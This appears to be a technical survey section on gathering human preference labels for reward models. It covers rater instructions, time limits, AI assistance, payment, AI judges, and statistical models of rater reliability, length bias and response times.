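
A shared procedure makes raters easier to train and their disagreements more informative, because those disagreements no longer come from different methods. It can also lead all the raters to misjudge the same pairs. Suppose five raters use different methods, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right 84% of the time. If all five switch to one procedure that is right 80% of the time but fails on the same pairs for everyone, agreement rises to 100% and the majority's accuracy falls to 80%. With only one label per pair, the shared procedure would be more accurate (80% rather than 70%), but the reward model could still learn a single strong bias from its errors.

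High agreement therefore can't settle the dispute. It also depends on which verdicts and pairs the developer removes. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, but only after keeping the three most similar of the three to five verdicts on each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely.

A reasonable compromise is to require a set procedure for checks that have a definite answer, such as looking up a figure or running the code, and let raters decide how to weigh the results. The developer can also give some pairs to a second group of raters that works differently. If the raters within each group agree on a pair but the two groups disagree, that pair is a good candidate for expert review.

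### How much time to allow

A short time limit prevents most checking and encourages raters to rely on first impressions and surface cues. That may be acceptable for simple judgments. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues report benefits from limiting the time crowdworkers had to judge relevance. But readers can often see at a glance what a document is about, and they need longer to find a factual error, such as a wrong boiling point in the third paragraph.

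More time doesn't help much by itself, either. In a pilot for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), raising the time limit improved accuracy only very slightly. The researchers then compared limits of 90 and 120 seconds. Longer limits helped most when people had only the passage, without selected quotations or arguments for the possible answers.

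Checking a response's facts takes minutes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people on Prolific judge whether single sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate, using online research. They completed about 25 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. In later rounds, which used harder sentences and gave many raters AI help, the pace was about 14 an hour. Raters who get two minutes for two responses full of factual claims therefore don't have time to check them.

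Extra time is also wasted if raters stop reading early, as many did in PreferRead. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of responses, but they didn't test this. The questions should be about something relevant to the verdict. In the pasta example, asking what boiling point each response gives would make raters find the two figures, though it wouldn't make them look up which is right. Asking about only a random fraction of pairs would keep the cost down, as long as raters can't tell in advance which ones.

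### Search, code and AI help

Projects set different rules about which tools raters can use. *Skywork-Reward-V2* required raters to use a search engine for fact-checking and to check code by having a language model run it. Raters could consult AI models but couldn't leave the verdict to them. Wang and colleagues encouraged searching but banned language models. Neither project compared its raters with a group working under different rules, so their results don't show how much the tools helped.

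Jain and colleagues compared different kinds of AI help. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, judged sentences that the fact-checker was unsure about. One group worked without it, and the others saw different parts of its output. The table shows raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences it was least sure about, split by whether its verdict was right.

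| What raters saw | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |

The quotations gave raters evidence without suggesting a conclusion. Search results alone had no clear effect, so the selection of quotations probably mattered. The full output helped more when the AI was right, but it encouraged raters to copy the AI when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

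In a later round with the same pool of raters, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made raters less accurate on the hard sentences. Unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, probably because of practice, though the better raters may also have been more likely to return. Either way, a developer should repeat such a test as raters gain experience.

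In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on questions where GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was unsure. Seeing the model's two most likely answers with explanations raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on tasks where the model's suggestions were right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where they were wrong. Splitting questions into smaller ones raised accuracy by 25 points on long reading passages but didn't help people spot deception, which can be present even when each part of a conversation looks fine.

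If raters do see an AI's opinion, they should record their own first. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which collects judgments about how AI agents handle private information, shows raters an AI's comparison only after they submit a verdict and an explanation. Jain and colleagues cite earlier evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance on the AI. Keeping the first and final verdicts also lets the developer see how often raters change their minds and whether the changes are improvements.

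### One verdict or separate criteria

Explicit criteria leave a record of why a response scored well. If raters wrongly credited the pasta answer with an accurate boiling point, the developer can find and correct the mistake. A specific criterion such as "gives the right boiling point" also encourages raters to check the answer, while a vague one such as "is thorough" can lead them to reward length.

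The case for a single verdict is that experts notice things nobody thought to list. Yang and colleagues mention creativity, strategic judgment and persuasive force. They also describe halo effects, in which an overall impression influences the score on every criterion, so the scores may be less independent than they look. The lawyers in their study recovered the intended ranking better with comparisons than with rubrics, though length may explain part of the difference.

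Scoring with criteria also costs more. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from partner firms at $1,000 an hour. At that rate, the median comparison took $32 worth of time and the median rubric score $78, not counting the cost of writing the rubric. Too many criteria may also lead raters to take the shortcuts that criteria are meant to prevent. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), raters compared responses to coding prompts on seven dimensions while imagining themselves as a particular kind of user. Several said they skimmed long responses and used heuristics. Agreement between raters was 94% on the original prompts but 40% on versions tailored to a user, which tended to be longer. There were few comparisons, and the tailored prompts were also more subjective, so length may not be the main cause.

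Yasunaga and colleagues used a simpler combination for general questions. Raters first said whether each response was correct, then which was better overall. This adds only two quick questions, and the developer can see when raters prefer a response they marked incorrect.

### Letting raters say "cannot tell"

A rater who must choose but can't judge the content has to guess or use a surface cue. Many rating screens offer a tie, but "about the same" and "cannot tell" mean different things. They match the two reasons for an even split in Xing's theory, which are that the responses are close in quality or that the difference between them is hidden. With a separate button for each, the developer can treat "about the same" as a real tie and send "cannot tell" cases to someone who will check them.

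*Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) compared forced choices between search results with judgments that allowed ties. Forced choices took less time and were consistent across more than 90% of triples (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), compared with about 75% when ties were allowed. But even a careful rater can be inconsistent when ties are allowed, because A may seem equal to B, and B to C, while the two small differences add up to a visible one between A and C.

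Weak preferences are also less stable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days and favored the same response in 68% of 75 cases. "Slightly better" verdicts were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on "much better" ones. Wang and colleagues removed any pair that at least one rater marked "neither response is valid". Such filters make a dataset cleaner, but they can also remove pairs with hidden differences, which would have been the most valuable to check.

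The main drawback of a "cannot tell" button is that raters can easily use it to avoid work. Jain and colleagues offered one but asked raters to avoid it, and counted each use as a wrong answer. A developer can instead check how often each rater uses it on control pairs that other raters can answer.

### How to pay them

Payment per label rewards speed. A rater who gets 50 cents for a two-minute comparison can earn $15 an hour, but loses $2.50 in earnings by spending ten extra minutes checking a response. Hourly pay removes that penalty, but it also covers time spent not working, so the developer needs some evidence of what raters do with the time.

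Bonuses for correct answers are hard to get right. Suppose that 5% of pairs are control pairs, raters can't recognize them, and checking raises accuracy from 65% to 95%. Checking a pair then raises a rater's expected earnings by only 1.5% of the bonus (5% of the 30-point gain in accuracy). To make up for the $2.50 a rater loses by spending ten extra minutes on checking, the bonus would have to be about $167 for each control pair answered correctly, so it is simpler to pay for the extra time.

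*How Humans Help LLMs* reviews other ways to monitor and reward raters, including expert review and contracts that compare raters' labels with each other. It argues that existing methods run into difficulties with preference data. Paying raters for agreement is especially risky when many of them share a shortcut. If most choose the longer response, a rater who wants the bonus has reason to choose it too, even after finding an error in it.

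### What a fixed budget buys

In Xing's model, the information in a label grows roughly with the square of the attention multiplier. A developer can use this to compare many quick labels with fewer checked ones. The example below assumes a budget of $10,000 and pay of $15 an hour. A checked label takes ten extra minutes, enough to check about four sentences at the pace of Jain and colleagues' first group.

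| | Quick labels | Checked labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time per label | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Cost per label | $0.50 | $3.00 |
| Number of labels | 20,000 | 3,333 |
| Attention multiplier | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Relative information (labels × multiplier²) | 800 | 3,333 |

The checked labels provide about four times as much information, although there are only a sixth as many. The square rule is an approximation for small log odds, and an exact calculation for a quality gap of 1 reduces the advantage to 3.3 times. Checking is worthwhile when it raises the multiplier by a factor of more than the square root of the cost ratio, which here is √6, or about 2.4. If quick raters had a multiplier of 0.5, their labels would provide more information than the checked ones (5,000 against 3,333).

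Checking also reduces the relative effect of a bias. Suppose each unit of length adds 0.3 to the log odds in both groups. One unit of length then counts as much as 1.5 units of quality for quick raters (0.3 divided by 0.2), but only 0.3 units of quality for raters who check.

The multipliers in the table are invented, but a developer can estimate their ratio by giving the same control pairs, balanced for length, to raters working under each set of conditions. For pairs with a quality gap of 1, raters who are right 55% of the time have a multiplier of 0.2, and raters who are right 73% of the time have a multiplier of 1. This takes many labels. Even with 1,000 quick ones, the margin of error on a multiplier of 0.2 would be about 0.12. The comparison also leaves out that fewer labels cover fewer prompts and usually fewer raters, so it may be best to buy quick labels where differences are obvious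 and checked labels where differences are likely to be hidden.

### Replacing raters with AI judges

On factual questions, AI judges are often more accurate than ordinary raters. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was right about 87.7% of all sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unassisted raters. In Xu and colleagues' broader set of tasks, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and a majority vote of people scored 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that when sorting texts into categories, AI agrees with human coders about as well as the coders agree with one another, while crowdworkers agree with the coders less.

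The accuracy of an AI judge depends heavily on its prompt and tools. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) made pairs of long factual answers and inserted errors into one answer of each pair. GPT-4o picked the better answer 63% of the time with a simple prompt and 78% with a more detailed one. Adding web search raised its accuracy to 81% with the simple prompt and 80% with the detailed one. Non-expert human raters were right 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie. The best instructions for AI judges may also differ from those for people. *AIR* (2025) recommends having AI judges score one response at a time with simple instructions, instead of comparing pairs or following detailed guidelines.

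AI judges can reintroduce bias toward the same surface cues. Findeis and colleagues cite evidence that response order and length affect AI judgments, and Soumik's AI judges favored Markdown more than the human raters did. Wang and colleagues add that GPT-4 favors its own responses. Asking one model many times doesn't remove these biases. But a developer can cheaply run thousands of balanced control pairs through an AI judge, which makes its biases easier to measure than a person's.

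A developer can also divide the work between AI judges and people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives AI judges similar pairs labeled by people as examples, and combines verdicts from several models to limit the bias of any one. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and sent the other 15% of sentences to people. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when those people saw the selected quotations. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points from a similar division, partly because their model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. A developer should therefore check an AI judge's confidence against known answers before using it to decide which pairs people see.

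Matters of taste are different because, as Jain and colleagues argue, people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. An AI judge can predict those preferences, but the developer needs new labels from people to check how accurate its predictions are.

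## Choosing a reward model that allows for different raters

A developer can change how the reward model learns from existing labels, whereas better instructions, time and tools only help with new ones. The standard model assumes that all raters judge by the same scores and are equally reliable. Each alternative drops part of that assumption or corrects for a known bias, and most need more information about the raters, the pairs of responses or the time each choice took.

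### One reliability number per rater

The smallest change gives each rater $i$ a number $\beta_i$ for how closely their choices follow the shared scores:

$$P_i(A\text{ over }B) = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

This is the attention multiplier with one value per rater. The developer needs to know who gave each label and has to assume that all raters go by the same scores. Liu and colleagues point out that each rater's value is also fixed across contexts, so a rater who knows physics but not law gets the same value for both.

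Dawid and Skene's 1979 method needs no known answers. It starts from a majority vote, counts how often each rater disagrees with it, weights the more accurate raters more heavily in the next vote, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. This requires several labels per item. Later extensions, which *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) mentions in its review of related work, estimate the raters' reliability and train the classifier together. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to preference labels. It estimates the true preferences along with a table for each rater, which lists the probability of each verdict (A, B or a tie) for each true preference.

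The invented pool of checkers, recall raters and length raters shows the limits of a single number. Suppose a developer fits the formula above to unlimited labels from this pool, and the right answer is longer in half of the pairs. In the best fit, scaled so that being right adds 1 point, each unit of length adds 0.31 points.

| Group | Fitted $\beta_i$ | Right when the right answer is longer: predicted (actual) | Right when it is shorter: predicted (actual) |
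|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 3.03 | 98% (95%) | 89% (95%) |
| Recall raters | 0.57 | 68% (65%) | 60% (65%) |
| Length raters | 0.47 | 65% (90%) | 58% (10%) |

Raising $\beta_i$ for the length raters would raise both of their predicted rates, so no value gives 90% in one column and 10% in the other. The fitted value is a compromise that makes them look almost as reliable as the recall raters. The fitted reward also keeps some weight on length, because that helps predict their very regular choices. It is still better than the pooled reward, in which a unit of length counted two-thirds as much as being right.

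A table of error rates has the same problem if "A" means the response on the left, since a length rater picks the left response half the time, whichever is better. The developer can fix this by calling the longer response A in every pair. The table then describes the length rater exactly, as someone who picks A 90% of the time whether or not it is better. But this fix works only for cues the developer has thought of.

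### A shrunken correction for each rater's scale

Raters who give scores can also differ in how they use the scale. *PEBS* keeps one reward model for everyone and adds a correction for each rater $j$:

$$\text{score}_j = a_j\, r + d_j + \text{error}$$

The slope $a_j$ is the number of points by which the rater's score rises for each point of reward, and the offset $d_j$ is the rater's general generosity. A rater with few scores gives a poor estimate of either, so the method pulls each estimate towards the average of all raters:

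$$a_j^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_j\, a_j^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega_j)\, a^{\text{average}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of true slopes between raters, and $V_j$ is the uncertainty in this rater's own estimate. If $\tau^2$ is 1 and $V_j$ is 3, the rater's own estimate gets a weight of a quarter. If that estimate is 5 and the pool average is 3, the adjusted slope is 3.5. As the rater gives more scores, $V_j$ falls and the adjusted slope moves closer to the rater's own estimate.

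The test on PRISM used 1,394 raters who had each given at least six scores. With one correction for everyone, the typical error in predicting new scores was 25.5 points out of 100. Separate corrections for each rater reduced it to 23.7, and shrinking those corrections reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.58% lower than with the single correction. A background questionnaire would be a poor substitute for the scores, because only one of six personal characteristics, gender, was clearly related to any part of the correction, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets.

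Most of that 8.58% comes from the offsets. The paper found that this part of the gain appears even after shuffling the rewards, because how generously someone scores can be learned without a reward model. When two responses are compared, the same offset applies to both and cancels out. A positive slope doesn't change which response wins either, and accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without the individual corrections. The method is therefore useful when the size of a score matters, as it does during reinforcement learning, but it can't fix a reward model that ranks a padded wrong answer above a short right one.

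### Several reward functions

A mixture model drops the assumption that all raters go by the same scores. It assumes that each rater belongs to one of several hidden groups, and that group $k$ has its own share $\pi_k$ of the raters and its own reward function $r_k$. The probability of all of rater $i$'s labels is then:

$$\sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \sigma\big(r_k(\text{chosen}_{ij}) - r_k(\text{rejected}_{ij})\big)$$

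Developers can fit this model by expectation–maximization, the same alternating procedure that sorts raters by their answers to control pairs. It estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each group, then trains every group's reward function on all the labels, weighting the loss on each label by the probability that its rater belongs to that group. The result can depend on the starting guess, so it is worth running the procedure from several different ones.

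Fitting a mixture of reward functions requires rater identities and many labels from each rater. It also assumes that each rater stays in one group, unless the developer lets group membership vary by prompt or label. With enough data from the invented pool, the mixture would recover three functions: the checkers' with a weight of 2.94 on correctness, the recall raters' with 0.62 on correctness, and a third with 2.20 on length. The recall raters' function is the checkers' multiplied by 0.21, so two reward functions plus a reliability number for each rater would describe the whole pool with fewer parts to estimate.

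The mixture would still not show which group to trust, because the labels would look the same if longer answers really were better. The choice matters because averaging the functions by group size leaves a weight of 0.66 on length, while using only the checkers' function leaves none. Each group's accuracy on control pairs can help the developer decide which group to trust.

### Predicting how raters will split

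Instead of giving each response a score, a model can look at both responses and predict the share of raters who would choose each. Li, Li and colleagues did this with language models in *Judging with Confidence* (2025). When several people have judged a pair, the developer can train the model to state the observed share. When there is only one label, reinforcement learning can use this reward, where $p$ is the stated probability that a rater prefers B, and $y$ is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 otherwise:

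$$\text{reward} = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

If 70% of raters prefer B, a model that predicts 70% receives an average reward of 0.79, while one that always predicts 100% receives 0.70. The model gets the highest average reward by predicting the true share, even though no single label shows what that share is.

The researchers compared 5,000 prompts with ten labels each against 50,000 prompts with one label each. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, using one label per prompt gave a lower squared error (0.076 against 0.097) and agreed with the majority more often (87% against 83%). But the two runs also used different training methods, so the result doesn't prove that spreading labels over more prompts is better. Rescaling an untrained judge's confidence by one fitted constant, a much simpler method, reached an error of 0.084. The training labels came from Gemini playing various personas, and human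 raters may disagree in different ways.

This kind of model fixes the poor fit caused by giving each response a single score. In the invented pool, it could learn that a short right answer gets 57.5% of the votes against a longer wrong one, however large the difference in length. But those votes include the ones cast for length, so a policy rewarded for a larger predicted share would still gain from writing longer responses. A predicted split of 50% also doesn't distinguish a matter of taste from an error that few raters noticed.

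### Taking length out of the score

When the developer already suspects one cue, a correction for it requires no information about raters. The developer splits the score into two parts and discards the second:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \lambda \cdot \text{length}(y)$$

In the pooled fit, the weight on length, λ, is 0.59. Without that term, being right adds 0.89 points regardless of length, so every right answer outscores every wrong one. Dropping the term assumes that length has no value beyond the content that $q$ already measures.

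If the developer estimates λ by fitting a line to finished scores against length, the slope will also include any tendency of longer answers to be better. For example, if true quality rises by 0.2 points per unit of length, the slope would be 0.79, and subtracting it would remove that 0.2 along with the bias. Training $q$ and λ together can instead leave some of the bias in $q$, because a neural network that reads the whole response can learn to reward length within $q$. The developer can test for both mistakes using pairs of responses with the same content at different lengths.

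The correction also treats every prompt alike, although some users want long answers. It leaves other cues in place as well. In the length-penalty run in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the policy's responses became shorter but more confident and less accurate.

### Dropping or down-weighting suspect labels

Ghafouri and colleagues propose multiplying the loss on each rater's labels by a reliability score that combines several consistency tests, for example by taking their average or the lowest of them:

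$$\text{loss} = \sum_i \text{reliability}_i \times \text{loss}_i$$

This assumes that the score measures how well a rater judges, but consistency may not measure that. Weighting the invented raters by how often they repeat a choice (90.5% for checkers, 82% for length raters and 54.5% for recall raters) makes a unit of length worth 0.69 times as much as being right, up from 0.66 without weighting. The method works much better with scores from control pairs balanced for length. If each rater is weighted by their accuracy above chance on those pairs, length raters get zero and the weight on length disappears. A single score can therefore be enough to exclude length raters, even though it can't describe how they judge.

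A different approach uses the reward model's own predictions to decide which labels are reliable. RIME, a method for robot-control tasks, treats labels that fit the predictions as correct and flips some of those that strongly contradict them. This is reasonable for random errors, since the model learns the majority pattern and the errors contradict it. But if the model has learned to reward length, the labels that contradict its predictions include those from raters who checked the answers and chose a short correct one over a much longer wrong one.

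Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on errors that depend on features of what the teacher compares. Their teachers were programs that had access to the true reward and gave the wrong label in 10% to 40% of comparisons. In one task, a simulated cheetah learned to run. Its average return was 309 when 40% of the labels were wrong at random, and 2 when the errors fell on the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain.

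Structured errors weren't always worse, though. When a teacher's errors depended on the size of a simulated walker's movements, RIME scored 271 at the 40% error level, against 120 with random errors. The researchers suggest that such regular errors can be easier to detect. In a separate test, a small vision-language model labelled images of a pole on a cart and was wrong 46% of the time. The policy trained on those labels still learned to balance the pole fairly well, whereas the same rate of random errors ruined the training. Most of the model's mistakes were between nearly identical images, so they did little harm.

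The researchers also compared RIME with three methods that don't filter labels. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the cases with the cheetah, 63% with the walker and 56% with a four-legged robot. They conclude that methods without filtering often do better. The cheetah results clearly support this, but RIME did better than chance on the other two tasks, since each of four equally good methods would fail to come first 75% of the time. None of these experiments involved text or human raters, but they show that a filter's success against random errors is poor evidence that it can handle a shared shortcut.

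### What response times could add

A rating screen can record the time of each choice at almost no cost. The usual theory for using it is the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of simple decisions in psychology. It assumes that a rater collects noisy evidence until the running total reaches a threshold, $+b$ for response A or $-b$ for response B. The average speed towards A, called the drift $v$, is the strength of the rater's preference for A. The model predicts both the choice and the average time:

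$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{b\tanh(bv)}{v}$$

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, but choices alone determine only the product of $b$ and $v$. A hasty rater with a threshold of 1 and a drift of 0.5 chooses A 73% of the time, and so does a cautious rater with a threshold of 2 and a drift of 0.25. But the hasty rater takes 0.92 units of time on average, while the cautious one takes 3.7.

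*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this to train reward models. If the threshold is 1 and a choice counts as +1 for A and −1 for B, the score gap equals the average choice divided by the average time. For the hasty rater, that is 0.46 divided by 0.92, or 0.5. Times are most useful when the gap is large. Once nearly everyone picks the same response, more labels add little information about how much better it is, but raters still choose faster as the gap grows. The method makes better use of raters' labels but doesn't allow for their differences, because it assumes that they all share one reward function.

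### Average preferences from anonymous raters

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They prove that choices and response times together identify the average preference in a pool of anonymous raters, even if each rater judges only once. The proof allows raters to have different drifts but requires them to share a threshold.

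The proof weights each choice by its response time, with a plus sign for A and a minus sign for B. With a threshold of 1, a choice after 0.5 units of time counts for about 1.0, one after 1 unit for 0.16, and one after 2 units for 0.004. The researchers constructed the weights so that a rater's signed weights average exactly to that rater's drift. Averaging over many strangers therefore gives their average drift. The method estimates the threshold from the fastest choices, because their timing depends mainly on how much evidence a rater requires and very little on which response the rater prefers.

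In simulations, the estimate kept improving with more data, while a standard fit to the choices levelled off at the wrong value. The researchers also tested both methods on 13,793 real decisions by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. They compared the direction of each method's estimated preference with the average of separate fits for each person. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the new method reached about 0.998, and the standard one stayed at 0.993 to 0.994. Response times therefore helped, but the standard fit was already close to a perfect match, and choosing between sums of money is much simpler than comparing two long answers.

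### Why different strategies break the common threshold

Raters who use different judgment strategies are unlikely to share a threshold for how much evidence they need before deciding. Someone who goes by a first impression or by length needs very little, while someone who checks the response needs much more. Echenique and colleagues proved that when thresholds differ, the estimated threshold approaches the lowest one in the pool.

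Under the formula, using the length raters' threshold for checkers would make the checkers' choices count for very little, so the quickest raters would determine the result almost alone. For example, if length raters have a threshold of 1 and checkers have a threshold of 2, a checker's choice after 3.7 units should count for about 0.10. With the length raters' threshold, it counts for less than 0.00001.

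Even with a common threshold, quick and consistent choices count as strong preferences in the model. A rater who takes two seconds to pick the longer answer seems to care a lot about length. A rater who checks facts spends much of their time finding a source, which can make their preference look weaker than it is. Echenique and colleagues show how to subtract a fixed delay, such as reading time, but not one that varies from rater to rater or pair to pair, as search time does.

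They suggest grouping raters by something the developer can observe, such as the type of task or the rating screen, and estimating a threshold for each group. A developer who has used control pairs to identify raters' strategies could group them by strategy instead, but nobody seems to have tried this with preference labels.

### A weak signal in real labels

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that faster choices reflect stronger preferences only among similar comparisons. It sorts one rater's comparisons by time and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger score gaps. If the rater took 1.2 seconds on one pair and 2.3 on another, the first should have the larger gap. The loss uses only this order, so it isn't affected if a rater is slow on everything. When a comparison has no others to rank against, the loss reduces to the standard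 one.

In simulations, the method matched the standard model's performance with 61% to 83% of the data. The method was less accurate than the standard model when it ranked times across all the simulated groups, which worked at different speeds.

The researchers then trained reward models on MultiPref, which records the time spent on each comparison. They ranked pairs within each rater and within groups of similar text length. They compared this with ranking pairs at random, by how strong the raters said their preference was, or by how much each pair's four raters agreed. They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench.

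| Order used in training | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 52.6 |
| Random | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 |
| Agreement between raters | 55.6 |

Response times did no better than random order. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect the reason is that MultiPref's recorded times also include answering questions about strength, truthfulness and the rater's reasons. A screen with fewer questions might give a better signal. Another reason could be that the same rater checks some pairs and skims others. Ranking times within each rater removes steady differences in speed between raters, but it doesn't correct for these changes in strategy.

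Agreement was the most useful signal, but using it to set score gaps would also strengthen the reward for length. Raters in the invented pool agree most when the right answer is also the longer one, so those pairs would get the largest gaps.

### Times in a task with known answers

Xing reanalyzed data from a much simpler task, which provide the clearest evidence that response times contain information the labels lack. In 31,854 trials, 25 people saw two tilted bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference, which ranged from zero to three steps.

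A one-step difference raised the log odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive person and by 2.70 for the most sensitive, which corresponds to being right about 61% and 94% of the time. Giving each rater a reliability number works well for this kind of variation, because everyone was trying to judge the same thing.

A single choice provided 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time provided 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, as the average fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest difference. That is far more than the choice provided, but identifying one of four equally common sizes takes 2 bits, so a developer would have to average many response times to learn much about one pair.

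People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. One extra second of looking at a bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step of real difference. Xing notes that looking may both influence a choice and result from one that is already forming.

Xing argues that the time raters take to choose could help distinguish two responses that are nearly equal from two whose difference is hard to detect. The task with the bars doesn't test the most worrying case, in which a rater misses the difference entirely. Everyone could see both bars in full, but a rater who never notices the wrong boiling point in the pasta example may choose quickly and feel certain.

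### Would a richer noise model be enough?

One could argue that all these failures come from models that are too simple. A more complex model could let reliability vary by topic, include a separate weight for each rater and cue, and allow each label to come from a different strategy. With enough of these parts, a model could describe almost any pool of raters.

A reward model with extra parts for rater differences could describe the same pool of raters in too many ways. Xing argues that because ordinary labels can't separate quality from attention and bias, neither a larger network nor a Bayesian prior can recover the true reward without outside restrictions. The extra parts help only when the developer has data to estimate them, such as control pairs or several labels from each rater.

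A general allowance for noise also treats two different problems as one. Some labels, such as those from a rater who chooses at random, contain no information about quality, and the developer can safely drop them or outweigh them with more attentive judgments. Other labels, such as those from a rater who judges by length, contain a lot of information about a different criterion. The developer has to separate that criterion from the rest of the reward and decide whether it deserves any weight.

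Raters' consistency isn't enough to decide which disagreements a reward model should treat as real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues propose dividing the variance in labels into measurement problems, estimated from inconsistent answers, and real preferences, estimated from consistent disagreement. Length raters are consistent and disagree with the checkers, so much of their effect would count as a real preference. That would be a mistake for a question about the boiling point of water, though it might be correct for the length of a bedtime story.

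### A guide by available data

The table suggests a starting point for each kind of data. A developer who has several kinds can combine the rows.

| Available data | Reasonable starting point | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous choices only | The standard model, with a length correction tested on pairs with the same content | Which other cues the raters used |
| Several labels per pair | A model that predicts the split between raters | Whether a split reflects taste or an error that few noticed |
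| Rater identities and many labels from each | A mixture of a few reward functions, with a reliability number per rater | Which group to trust |
| Rater identities and numerical scores | Shrunken corrections for each rater's scale | Whether the shared reward ranks responses correctly |
| Response times | The standard model, adding times only if they beat shuffled times on held-out data | Whether a quick choice reflects a clear preference or a shortcut |
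| Control pairs balanced for length, with rater identities | Weights based on each rater's accuracy above chance | Cues that the control pairs don't vary |

The developer should test the chosen model against the standard one on control pairs that neither was trained on. In some of these pairs, the wrong answer should be longer than the right one by more than is usual in the training data, because the standard model failed on such pairs in the invented example.
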